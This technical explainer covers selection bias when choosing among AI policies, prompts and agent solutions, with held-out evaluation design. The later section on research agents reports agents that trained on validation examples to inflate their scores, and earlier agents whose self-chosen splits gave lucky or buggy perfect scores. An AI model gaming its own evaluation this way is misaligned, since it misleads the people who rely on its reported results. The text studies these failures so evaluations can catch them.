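Kleywegt and Shapiro tested SAA on a stochastic knapsack problem. A contractor chooses which projects to take on, each with a known reward but an uncertain need for some resource, such as working hours. If the chosen projects need more than the available amount, the contractor pays a penalty for every extra unit. The researchers made the needs normally distributed so that they could calculate the exact true value of every choice and judge the SAA choice against it.

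They used six problems with 10 projects, which allow 1,024 choices, and six with 20 projects, which allow about a million. In each group they generated five problems at random and designed one to be hard, with many choices close to the best. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 independent samples and recorded how often the choice that did best in the sample was truly the best, or within 1% to 5% of it.

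The chance of getting within 5% of the best value rose quickly with the sample size, even on the hard problems. The chance of finding the exact best choice rose much more slowly on the hard problems than on the random ones, and somewhat more slowly with 20 projects than with 10.

In another experiment, they solved each problem repeatedly with fresh samples, gradually increasing the sample size. On two of the random problems with 10 projects, they found the best choice within three attempts using samples of 20. On the hard 10-project problem, it took six attempts with samples of 120. On the hard problem with 20 projects, they never found the best choice in 270 attempts with samples of up to 1,000, although they found the second-best choice three times.

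These results suggest that the worst-case formula is pessimistic when most candidates are clearly bad. Twenty observations would be far too few for 1,024 unrelated policies with nearly equal scores. But in the knapsack problem, many combinations are obviously poor, and two combinations that share most of their projects also share most of their random variation. The evidence comes from only 12 artificial problems with well-behaved randomness. Kleywegt and Shapiro also construct a problem with just three candidates in which a rare, large outcome can make the required sample arbitrarily large.

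### When the candidates form a continuum

A union bound adds up one probability for each candidate, so it can't directly handle infinitely many. The standard solution is to cover the possible settings with a fine grid. If the true score changes only gradually as the settings change, every setting has nearly the same true score as a nearby grid point, and the developer can apply the union bound to the grid.

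The number of grid points needed is called a covering number. With n settings, a range of width D and a spacing of ν, it is at most about (D/ν)^n. Its logarithm grows in proportion to n, and so does the number of items. If L is the fastest rate at which the true score can change, the bound that Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give becomes

N ≥ (12σ²/ε²) × [n × ln(2DL/ε) + ln(1/α)]

when the developer takes the best setting in the sample.

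This may be practical for three or four settings, but it is useless for a model with a billion weights. Even if the logarithm beside n were only 1, a σ² of 0.168 and a tolerance of 2 points would require about 5 trillion items. A smaller sample may still work, but this bound can't guarantee it. The bound also doesn't apply if a developer trains 20 models on other data and uses the selection set only to choose among them, because there are then only 20 candidates, however many weights each model has.

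For some continuous problems, the guarantees don't depend on the covering number. *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation* (Liu and Tong, 2024) starts from a mismatch between theory and experiment. Stochastic mirror descent, an alternative to SAA that adjusts the settings step by step as data arrive, had guarantees without a covering number. The guarantees for SAA were worse by a factor roughly equal to the number of settings, yet SAA did about as well in experiments.

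Liu and Tong remove most of that difference for convex problems, where the loss at a weighted average of two settings is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. They assume that the slope of the loss has limited variance across data points, and that the expected loss is the sum of a smooth part and a part with a limited slope. Below, ε is the average amount by which the chosen setting's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible one. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, plain SAA needs a number of data points proportional to 1/ε when ε is small. For other convex losses, they add a small penalty for moving away from a starting point, and the number needed is proportional to 1/ε².

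Earlier results without a covering number required one limit on how steeply the loss could change to hold for every possible data point. Even a simple linear problem with normally distributed costs breaks that condition, because a normal variable has no upper limit.

The number of settings can still matter indirectly. Liu and Tong acknowledge earlier proofs that, in general, the amount of data SAA needs must grow with the number of settings. Their results are compatible with those proofs because the variance and slope limits may also grow with that number. The new bounds could help a developer tune the weights on several graders' scores with a convex loss. They don't cover the weights of a neural network, whose training loss isn't convex, or a search for the highest pass rate.

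### An interval for the optimality gap

Once the developer has chosen a policy, call it c, they can estimate how much better the best policy on the list might be. Mak and colleagues designed a procedure for this that works for almost any kind of candidate. For AI policies, it runs as follows:

1. Draw several fresh batches of items, usually 20 to 30, that had no influence on the choice of c.
2. Run every policy on each batch. Find the highest observed score in the batch and subtract c's score on the same items.
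3. Average these differences over the batches, and calculate their standard deviation s.
4. Report an interval from zero to the average plus t × s/√B, where B is the number of batches and t comes from Student's t distribution. For 30 batches and 95% confidence, t is about 1.70.

The average of the step 2 differences over many batches is close to normally distributed, which justifies the interval, even though the individual differences are not normal because each one involves a maximum.

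Using the same items for both scores has two advantages. The estimate can't be negative, because c is one of the policies from which the highest score is taken. Much of the sampling error also cancels, especially when c is close to the best policy. Mak and colleagues describe another version that uses separate items for the two scores, so it has to allow for two sampling errors. Its estimate can be negative, in which case the analyst replaces it with zero.

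The gap estimate is too high on average for the same reason that a winning score is. The highest observed score in a batch averages at least as much as the best true score, while c's score on fresh items is unbiased. Therefore

E[max M − M(c)] ≥ max μ − μ(c).

The right side is the true gap. The error is safe for a developer who wants an upper limit, but it can hide that c is already the best policy. In the knapsack experiments, Kleywegt and Shapiro often had the best choice early, but then had to increase the sample size several times before the estimated gap was small enough to stop. This bias was the main cause, and it was largest where many choices were nearly as good as the best.

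### Using a cached table of scores

In stochastic programming, the main expense is solving a new optimisation problem for every batch. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, therefore developed a version that needs only one batch. The gap estimate is the leader's mean score minus c's mean score on that batch, and the interval runs from zero to

[M(leader) − M(c)] + z × s/√N.

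Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences between the leader and c across the N items, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

A developer with a cached table of every policy's item scores has a different reason to prefer this version. Finding the leader in such a table takes almost no computation, but the items are expensive, and splitting them into small batches makes the bias worse. Suppose 20 policies all have a true pass rate of 70%, so the true gap is zero, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6. The developer chose one policy earlier and has now run all 20 on 1,500 new items. The table below shows roughly what each version would give.

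| Division of the 1,500 items | Average gap estimate (points) | Typical upper limit at 95% confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 batches of 50 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 2 batches of 750 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 batch of 1,500 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The single batch has a serious weakness when c leads again on the new items. The leader and c are then the same policy, so the estimated gap and its standard deviation are both zero. The interval has no width, and the developer may conclude that c is certainly the best. Suppose there are only two policies, with the same correlation, and c is one point worse than the other. On 500 new items, c comes out ahead about 29% of the time, and each time the interval wrongly excludes the true one-point gap.

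Bayraksan and Morton found the same failure in a small model of electricity generation. With samples of 500, the best solution and one inferior solution each ranked first about 45% of the time. When they assessed the inferior solution, the single-batch interval contained the true gap far less often than the intended 90%.

Their remedy is to split the items into two batches and average the two gap estimates and the two variances. The interval then has zero width only if c leads in both halves, which happens about 12% of the time in the example with two policies. For the electricity model, the two-batch intervals still contained the true gap less than 90% of the time. On a newsvendor problem with 50 sampled days in total and a target of 90%, the single-batch interval contained the true gap 87.6% of the time and the two-batch interval 92.7%. The original procedure reached 98.7%, but it used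 30 batches of 50 days each. In a later tutorial, *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, Bayraksan and Morton (2009) recommend two batches when the original procedure would take too much computation and the user particularly wants to avoid intervals that are too narrow.

For a finite list, a cached table allows a more direct remedy. The developer calculates

M(j) − M(c) + z × s(j)/√N

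for every other policy j, where s(j) is the standard deviation of the paired differences between j and c. The largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative, is an upper limit on the gap. One of the policies on the list is truly the best. The limit for that policy is high enough about 95% of the time, and the largest limit is at least as high, so the developer doesn't need to adjust z for the number of policies. In the example with 20 equal policies, this gives about the same 3.1 points as the single batch, but it doesn't collapse to zero just because c leads again.

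If the upper limit is too high to be useful, the developer has to find out why. The tutorial lists bias, sampling error and a poor candidate as possible reasons, and offers a way to reduce the bias. The analyst calculates the average gap estimate with all N items, with halves and with quarters. Calling these G₁, G₂ and G₄, the corrected estimate is

G₁ − (G₂ − G₁)² / (G₄ − G₁).

How much the estimate grows as the batches get smaller indicates how much bias is left in the full batch. In the example with 20 equal policies, the three estimates average about 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 points, from the largest batch size to the smallest, and the correction lowers the first to about 1.2. The correction removes only a sixth of the bias. This is cautious because removing too much would make the upper limit invalid.

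All these intervals rely on samples large enough for normal approximations. Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, develop limits that don't require a large sample. Such guarantees can require a much larger allowance for sampling error. For pass/fail scores on 1,500 items, replacing the normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality would raise the allowance from about 1.7 points to 6.3.

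The developer needs new items to estimate the gap, meaning how much they could still gain by choosing a different policy from the same list. The chosen policy leads on the original selection set by construction, so the gap estimated there would always be zero. Every serious contender has to run on the new items, which takes more evaluation runs than testing the winner alone. A small gap is not evidence that the chosen policy meets the release threshold.

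### Would a more cautious objective choose better?

A developer could choose a policy using a distributionally robust objective instead of the highest mean. This treats the sampled items as only a rough guide to the true distribution. For each policy, the developer finds the lowest mean that any reweighting of the items can produce while staying within a chosen distance of equal weights. The developer then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case mean. For small distances, the worst-case mean is close to the observed mean minus a multiple of its standard error.

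With pass/fail scores on a shared set of items, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case mean gives the same result as choosing the one with the highest observed score, apart from possible ties. The worst reweighting shifts weight from the items a policy passed to those it failed, and the resulting mean depends only on the policy's pass rate. A higher pass rate never gives a lower worst-case mean. This holds for all the usual measures of distance that compare the new weights with the old ones item by item, as long as the developer uses the same distance for every policy.

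When items are scored with partial credit, the policy with the highest average may not be the one that ranks first on the robust objective. Suppose policy A averages 70 out of 100 on 500 items with a standard deviation of 20, and policy B averages 71 with a standard deviation of 45. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves 68.5 for A and 67.7 for B, so A ranks first on the robust objective. But if the two policies' scores have a correlation of 0.6 and the developer knows nothing else about them, B has about a 73% chance of having the higher true score. Choosing A could still be sensible if the developer dislikes variable results, or has a prior that would pull B's noisier score down further than A's, as in Smith and Winkler's method.

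Robust selection is more useful when the mix of items in deployment may differ from that in the test. Suppose policy C passes 84% of English requests and 60% of requests in other languages, while policy D passes 72% and 70%. With equal numbers of both, C passes 72% overall and D passes 71%. If 80% of real requests are in other languages, D passes 70.4% and C passes 64.8%. A developer who is unsure of the mix might reasonably choose D. However, the robust objective has to reweight the two language groups as wholes, because reweighting individual pass/fail items would still rank C first.

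The worst-case mean can also serve as a cautious estimate of the winner's true score. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* favours robust objectives mainly as a way to limit the chance of an over-optimistic evaluation. The amount subtracted from each score has to account for the number of candidates. With 20 equal policies and independent errors, subtracting 1.645 standard errors still leaves the winner's figure above its true score about 64% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would require subtracting about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.7 points with 500 items.

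## When prompt search, training or an AI agent does the choosing

The methods so far assume that the developer has a complete list of candidates before looking at any scores. In automated search, each score affects which candidates come next. For example, a prompt optimiser tests an instruction, gives a language model the results, and has it write a new instruction to test. An AI research agent does much the same with training code.

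Later candidates can then inherit the luck of earlier ones. Suppose a prompt has a true pass rate of 70% and scores exactly 70% on 500 items. An optimiser writes ten variants with the same true pass rate, but each rewording redraws the result on a random tenth of the items. The best variant scores about 71.4% on average. The optimiser then writes ten variants of that prompt, which on average keep nine-tenths of the amount by which its score exceeds 70%, and the best of them adds some luck of its own. After five rounds the leader scores about 75.6%, although every prompt still has a true pass rate of 70%. The best of a fixed list of 50 equally good prompts with independent errors would score only about 74.6% on average.

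It is also unclear how many candidates to put into the formulas. The optimiser wrote 50 variants, but with different items it would have written different ones, and any of those might have won. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the possible feedback instead. In one experiment, a research agent submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. The validation items can influence the agent only through these yes-or-no answers, so two sets of items that give the same answers lead to the same models. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, and a union bound has to allow for all of them. With 5,000 items, the bound guarantees that the seventh model's observed score is within 4.7 points of its true score, compared with 2.4 points for the first model.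 If the agent saw exact scores, each answer could take thousands of values instead of two, and the number of possible sequences would be far higher.

### One winner or the whole procedure

A developer who has finished a search and is about to ship the result needs to know how good that particular policy is. Other decisions depend on how good the search is on average. A developer might be choosing which of two base models to tune, or how much to spend on tuning, or might plan to rerun the optimiser every month on new data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this second quantity the performance of the tune-then-deploy procedure. For a search budget B, it is

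θ(B) = E[μ(w(B))],

where w(B) is the policy that the search returns. The average is over the items that the search might have used and over its own random choices. Without a search, w(B) is always the same policy and the two questions have the same answer. With one, a held-out set can show that this month's winner is good, but next month's search may do worse.

The procedure's performance depends on the budget, so describing it requires a curve. The best observed score can't fall as the search continues, because the search keeps its best result so far. But performance on fresh data can level off or fall while the observed score is still rising, so the developer needs a curve of performance on fresh data to see where to stop.

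Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often this happens when developers tune settings such as a model's learning rate, in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They reanalysed seven collections of published runs that included both validation and test scores. They define overtuning as how much worse the current leader does on test data than the best earlier leader. Like the optimality gap, overtuning can be zero even when the winning score is inflated.

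In 38.5% of the runs, tuning barely improved the test score. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a configuration that did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried. Some collections had almost no overtuning, while in others it affected more than half of the runs. These searches tried random configurations or worked through a fixed grid, so performance on fresh data can fall even when the search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new candidates.

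A search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next can inflate the validation score further and still be worth using. Schneider and colleagues describe a comparison of one such method, Bayesian optimisation, with random search on 64 data sets. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test scores, but its final choices did slightly better on the test data. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap that came from picking the highest scorer, but the part that came from adapting to the scores could persist.

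### How SIREN works

Estimating θ(B) directly means rerunning the whole search many times. Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SIREN, which starts after a single search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search kept.
2. Run every candidate on the shortlist on a separate pool of items.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. On one half, calculate each candidate's mean score S(k) and give the candidate a weight proportional to exp(S(k)/τ). A smaller τ puts more of the weight on the leader.
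4. On the other half, calculate each candidate's mean score again and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Bootstrap over the items to get a confidence interval.

The result estimates the true score of a rule that deploys one candidate from the shortlist at random, using the weights as probabilities. Since the weights and the scores come from different items in each split, a candidate's luck in step 3 doesn't carry over to step 4.

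An item can affect the result through the scores in step 4 and through the weights in step 3. The bootstrap estimates each item's total influence, multiplies it by a random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the products. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the result would vary with a different pool, without rerunning the search. Using the same random numbers for every model and budget preserves the correlations between their scores and gives a confidence band for the whole budget curve.

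The weights have to change smoothly with the scores. If step 3 picked only the leader, two nearly equal candidates would swap places from split to split, and the bootstrap would not capture this variation. Zhang and colleagues simulated two candidates with 500 items and varied the difference in quality between them. With smooth weights, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. Picking only the leader lowered this to 89.8% when the candidates were close but not equal.

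Another simulation compared two systems whose candidates all had the same true pass rate, about 59.6%. One system always had 3 candidates, and the other had between 3 and 50. On 500 items, the best observed score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. The system with 50 candidates had the higher best score 94% of the time, so comparing best scores mostly measured how many candidates each system had tried. SIREN's estimates were within 0.3 points of the true value on average. Its intervals for the two systems always overlapped, so it never identified either system as better, but requiring separate intervals is a stricter test than comparing scores.

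### Tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used random search and DSPy, a framework that writes and tunes prompts automatically, with four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Each search used 100 items and kept a shortlist of ten prompts (random search) or six (DSPy). The final scores came from a separate pool of 1,251 maths or 1,101 law items. This gave 176 combinations of model, subject, tuner and budget.

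For each combination, they asked whether tuning beat the default prompt. They got the reference answer by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores. They also calculated each method's error against a target based on how that method chooses a prompt.

| Method | Verdicts that match the reference (of 176) | Average error against the reference (points) | Average error against the method's own target (points) |
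|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the whole pool | 109 | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Winner on one part, scored on the other | 121 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 135 | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 167 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The winner's score and the reference led to different conclusions in 67 cases, but luck explains only part of this. For the model Phi-3.5 on maths, with random search and the smallest budget, the default prompt scored 19.2% and the winning prompt 23.4%. SIREN's estimate for the tuned system was 17.4%, which would put it below the default instead of above it. But when Zhang and colleagues chose the winner on one part of the pool and scored it on the other, it averaged 23.5% over ten splits, so the winner's lead over the default was not just luck.

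SIREN's estimate is so much lower because it weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. The MMLU-Pro experiments set τ to 1 and measure scores from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scores ten percentage points higher than another gets only about 1.1 times its weight. SIREN was therefore estimating something close to the average score of the whole shortlist, which included some poor prompts. A developer who intended to deploy the top prompt had good reason to prefer it to the default.

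Across all 176 cases, the winner's score on the whole pool averaged about 0.8 points higher than the held-out score averaged over ten splits. This 0.8 is probably a better guide to the inflation than the 1.85 points in the table, though part of it arises because selecting on a smaller set yields worse prompts. The 0.22 points in the last column is probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues treated the observed table as the whole distribution when they calculated it, so any luck a prompt had on those items counted as real ability.

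The method can still show whether a larger search budget helps. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths with DSPy, the default prompt scored 24.9%. SIREN's estimate for the tuned system rose from 27.8% with the smallest budget to 29.6% with the largest. For GLM-4, the estimate stayed between 24.9% and 25.3%, slightly below the default prompt's 25.5%.

SIREN's guarantees hold only for the frozen shortlist, a smooth selection rule and a large pool of items. They do not cover choosing a single winner outright or the different shortlist that a new search might produce. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by rerunning a simple random search on the law questions with the model Qwen3-8B, using five sets of development items and two random seeds for each. The prompts from these ten searches averaged 35.2% on further items, compared with 34.7% for SIREN's weighting rule applied to the first search.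 The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, too wide to tell whether one search is a reliable guide to the whole procedure.

Nested cross-validation estimates θ(B) more directly. The developer sets aside a fifth of the items, runs the entire search on the rest, scores the returned policy on the held-out fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Zhang and colleagues needed 20 complete searches for one model and one budget, with four seeds for each fifth.

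### Prompt optimisers on small validation sets

Many published prompt optimisers choose prompts using far fewer items than the MMLU-Pro experiments used for their final scores. With 24 items and a pass rate of two-thirds, the standard error of a score is almost 10 percentage points. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimised prompts each passed 16 of 24 development items, but one scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the other on 120 held-out items.

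Gains in validation scores usually carry over only in part. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports on 17 edited prompts that an optimiser returned. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The validation and test gains were 2.9 and 2.6 points on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 15.0 and 8.9 points on the other benchmarks. Of the 12 runs with a higher validation score, three did worse on the test items, by one item each. The optimiser had also used the validation items as feedback for writing the prompts, so the gap between validation and test gains reflects more than luck in the final choice.

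A small set can still be enough to find a better prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks to improve an agent that researches questions and writes up the answers. On 500 test tasks about other topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the validation tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

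Some searches do much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA tuned prompts on 30 examples, and the tuned prompts scored 34.0% on test questions, against 62.4% for the original prompt. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point difference is hard to attribute to noise. A developer can catch a failure like this by including the original prompt in the held-out check. *DLPO* (2025) found a gap of about 10 points between its optimised prompt's training and validation scores, even at the best point in the search.

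Even a short prompt can hold enough information to overfit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 different 32-token prompts. For a search over that many prompts with 5,000 items, the corresponding bound in Bertran and colleagues guarantees only that the observed score is within about 20 points of the true one. Most of those prompts would be gibberish that no optimiser would write. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore derives tighter bounds from a more informative prior, which gives plausible prompts more weight before the search uses any data.

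### AI research agents that pick their own submission

AI research agents search over whole programs. On MLE-bench, they enter past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, try many solutions and submit one. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared choosing the solution by validation score, as is usual, with choosing it by hidden test score. Choosing by test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This probably overstates what better selection could gain, because the same test scores decide the medals, so choosing by them favours solutions that were lucky on the test items.

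Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found in *AIRA2* that much of the problem came from how agents scored their solutions. In earlier systems, each agent could choose its own validation split and report its own score. Some solutions looked good because of a lucky split, and others had a bug that produced a perfect score. Using separate splits also loses the advantage of comparing candidates on the same items.

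The AIRA2 system divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. A separate program does the scoring, and the agents never see the labels in the last two parts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on 30 competitions, three times each, and measured the share of human competitors it would have beaten. With this protocol, the average rose from 71.8% after 24 hours of search to 76.0% after 72. Without it, the average barely changed over the same period, from 56.8% to 56.3%.

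The separate set for the final choice contributed little to this. Choosing on the 10% that had guided the search gave almost the same test performance, and in both cases performance kept improving over time. A separate set can also make the final models worse, because it leaves less data for everything else. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 data sets in which using a separate set had this effect.

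Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the decline in earlier systems. Choosing a solution that scored well because of a lucky split is still a case of the optimiser's curse. Even with the new protocol, a solution chosen by test score would have ranked about 4 points higher after 24 hours.

Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting in agents that saw only scores. Their Claude Opus agents worked on eight data sets for up to several hundred rounds, and scores on validation and holdout data stayed close throughout. When the agents got only yes-or-no answers, the gaps between validation and holdout scores on the five classification tasks were 0.0 to 1.9 points, and the final models were at least as good. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 items for each classification task, so the scores contained little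 noise to exploit.

The agents' solutions were also simple. At 38 of 41 points where an agent had improved its best score, a new agent given a 32-token description and the training data could match the result to within 5%. A strategy that fits into so few words can't contain much detail about particular validation items.

### Training on the items

The same agents overfitted badly once they could see the validation examples themselves. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and on several tasks made memorisation more advantageous by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples, and validation scores then kept rising while holdout scores stalled or fell. New agents given a 128-token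 description of the strategy, but no validation data, failed to match the validation score at each of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

Gradient-based training is a stronger form of the same search because it gets much more information from each item. A prompt optimiser that receives only the average score on 500 pass/fail items gets one of 501 possible values, or less than nine bits of information, per evaluation. The gradient for a single item shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss on that item. Training can therefore adjust millions or billions of weights to suit individual items, whereas a search over finished policies can only select candidates that happen to do well on them.

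In the extreme case, a model memorises every answer. If its true pass rate is 70% and it passes all 500 items, the inflation is 30 points, compared with 5.6 for the five rounds of prompt search and 3.8 for the best of 20 independent policies. Training doesn't always go this far, and a model may learn something general from the items. But you can't tell which has happened from the score on those items, because both would raise it.

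## Building the held-out check

Testing a policy on new items can show whether it has learned something general or has only adapted to the items it was originally scored on. The policy's score on held-out items is unbiased, however long the search was, because those items did not influence how the developer built or chose the policy.

In the running example, the best of 20 equally good policies scores about 74% on the 500 selection items. On 2,000 held-out items, its score averages 70%, with a standard error of about 1 point. The chance that it scores 72% or higher falls from 98% on the selection items to about 3% on the held-out items.

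### Why the procedure needs three samples

Kleywegt and Shapiro include such a check in their SAA algorithm. Finding the best solution for a sample usually takes much more computing than evaluating a given solution, so they optimise on a small sample and re-evaluate the result on a larger, independent one. Similarly, running 20 AI policies on 500 items takes 10,000 runs, while running only the winner on another 2,000 items takes 2,000.

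The algorithm draws several small samples, finds the best solution for each, and keeps whichever does best on the larger sample. Kleywegt and Shapiro treat the error in that solution's score on the larger sample as zero on average. This is right for a single solution, but picking the best of several on the larger sample brings the optimiser's curse back. In a final screening step they collect more observations for the leading candidates and average them with the old ones, so the final estimate still includes data used to pick the winner.

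Suppose the developer in the running example takes the five best policies from the selection set, runs them all on the 2,000 held-out items, and reports the highest of the five scores. That score is about 1.2 points too high on average if the errors are independent, and about 0.75 points too high if they have a correlation of 0.6. The inflation is less than a third of that on the selection set, but the developer is reporting the inflated score as a held-out result.

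The remedy is a third sample:

1. Build the policies with one set of items, which the developer can use freely for training, prompt search and debugging.
2. Run the finished candidates on a second set and choose one.
3. Run only the chosen policy on a third set and report that score.

A developer who starts with finished policies and compares them once needs only the last two sets. The second set may also add little if the search set is large, as in the AIRA2 experiments, where choosing on the items that had guided the search worked almost as well. A developer needs the third set to get an unbiased score. If they get a poor result and then try the runner-up on the same items, the third set has become another selection set.

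### Dividing a fixed pool

With a fixed number of items, every item in the held-out set is one that can't help choose the policy. If all 20 policies are equally good, this costs nothing. To see the trade-off, suppose instead that their true pass rates are normally distributed around 70% with a standard deviation τ of 2 points, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The part of the error that can change the ranking has a standard deviation of s = SE × √(1 − ρ), and the average optimality gap is

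τ × e(K) × [1 − τ / √(τ² + s²)].

The best of the 20 policies is on average 3.7 points better than their mean. The table shows how close the developer gets to that gain with different splits of 2,500 items.

| Selection items | Held-out items | Average optimality gap (points) | Standard error of the held-out score (points) | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,250 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7,250 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12,000 |
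| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 26,250 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 40,500 |

Raising the selection set from 500 items to 2,000 improves the chosen policy by about 0.4 points on average, but it also doubles the standard error of the check and more than triples the number of runs. Cutting the selection set to 250 items saves runs, but it makes the chosen policy 0.4 points worse and the check barely more precise. A developer who has to release a policy and doesn't need to know how good it is could use every item for selection, while one deciding whether to release a policy at all will want most of the items in the held-out set.

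The result doesn't depend much on the spread of the true scores. With 500 selection items, the average gap is 0.7 points if the standard deviation is 1 point and 0.3 points if it is 5, because large differences are easy to detect and missing a small one makes the chosen policy only slightly worse than the best.

### When holding out items weakens the policy

The policies in that table are already trained, so the items only affect which one is selected. If the developer also uses some of the items for training, a larger held-out set leaves fewer to train on, which makes the policy worse.

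*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives a simple example where this matters a lot. An analyst can accept or skip each of 100 options, of which 14 are worth +1 and the rest −1. The analyst sees only three noisy measurements of each option, each with a variance of 2, and accepts every option whose average measurement is positive. On average, the accepted options appear to be worth 18.4 in total but are really worth 3.0.

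Leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly makes the choice with two measurements and scores it on the third, gives −1.9. This estimate is almost exactly right for a policy built from two measurements per option, but the analyst will use all three, so the negative value does not show that skipping everything would be better. Gupta and colleagues instead correct the original score by estimating how the best achievable value responds to noise. Their method leaves all the data available for making the choice, but it works only for certain kinds of optimisation problem.

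Losing a third of such scarce data is an extreme case, and a developer who holds out a tenth of a large training set will hardly notice the loss. Some developers retrain on all the data after the check and release the retrained policy. The held-out score then probably understates that policy's performance a little, but nobody has tested the policy itself.

### One split, many splits or nested cross-validation

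A single random split is the simplest design, and it tests the policy that the developer will release, but one small held-out set can be unusually easy or hard. In the prompt-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the default prompt for Qwen2-7B scored 25.7% on the maths questions. Prompts tuned with the smallest DSPy budget scored 21.7% on a single split and averaged 25.3% over ten splits. Most of the other models also scored lower on the single split than on their ten-split average, so the half used for scoring was probably harder. The default prompt's score reflected the whole pool of questions, so the hard half put only the tuned prompts at a disadvantage. Scoring the default prompt on the same held-out questions would have removed much of this problem.

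Averaging results over repeated splits evens out the luck of any one division. But different splits can choose different policies, so the average measures the performance of the rule "choose the best on half of the items", not of one particular policy. The splits also share items, so ten splits of 2,500 items provide only as much evidence as the 2,500 items themselves. A developer who treats the ten results as independent will report an interval that is too narrow.

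Nested cross-validation splits the items into fifths and sets each fifth aside in turn. Each time, the developer reruns the whole selection procedure on the remaining items, where an inner round of cross-validation can compare the candidates, and then scores the chosen policy on the fifth set aside. The developer averages the five scores, having used every item for checking exactly once.

The inner round has to cover every choice that depends on the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, includes among these choices the input variables, the decision threshold and the type of model. If a developer looks at all the items to decide which tools to give the agent, and then runs nested cross-validation only on the prompts, they have already used the outer parts to choose the tools.

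The method suits small data sets and long lists of candidates. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) uses it to choose among many prediction pipelines with limited survey data while letting every observation contribute to the evaluation. The method's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of model fits in the inner search as the number of outer parts times inner parts times configurations, so five outer parts, five inner parts and 50 configurations require 1,250 fits.

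That drawback doesn't apply to finished policies, because there is nothing to fit. A developer who has every policy's score on every item can do the whole calculation without running the policies again.

Like repeated splits, nested cross-validation evaluates a procedure. The five parts may yield five different policies, and the developer will normally release a sixth, which was chosen using all the items and has not been tested on held-out items. A single large held-out set is therefore usually better for a release decision. Nested cross-validation is more useful when the pool is too small to divide, or when the developer wants to know whether a tuning method is worth running again.

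### Policies that answer differently each time

A language model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions and not another. The variance of a single result is the sum of the two:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

If the developer runs each of N items R times and averages, the standard error is

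√[(data variance + prediction variance/R) / N].

Repeated runs shrink only the prediction part of the variance. How much this helps depends on how the pass probability varies from item to item. Wang found that many benchmarks are fitted well by a simple distribution in which most items have a pass probability near 0 or 1. Under this distribution, the two parts of the variance are equal for a single policy, so each is 0.105 in the running example, half of 0.21.

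| Use of the runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 items, one run each | 1.02 |
| 2,000 items, five runs each | 0.79 |
| 2,000 items, unlimited runs | 0.72 |
| 10,000 items, one run each | 0.46 |

If the final check has 10,000 runs, using them on new items is much better than repeating items. Repeats make sense when new items are scarce or expensive to write.

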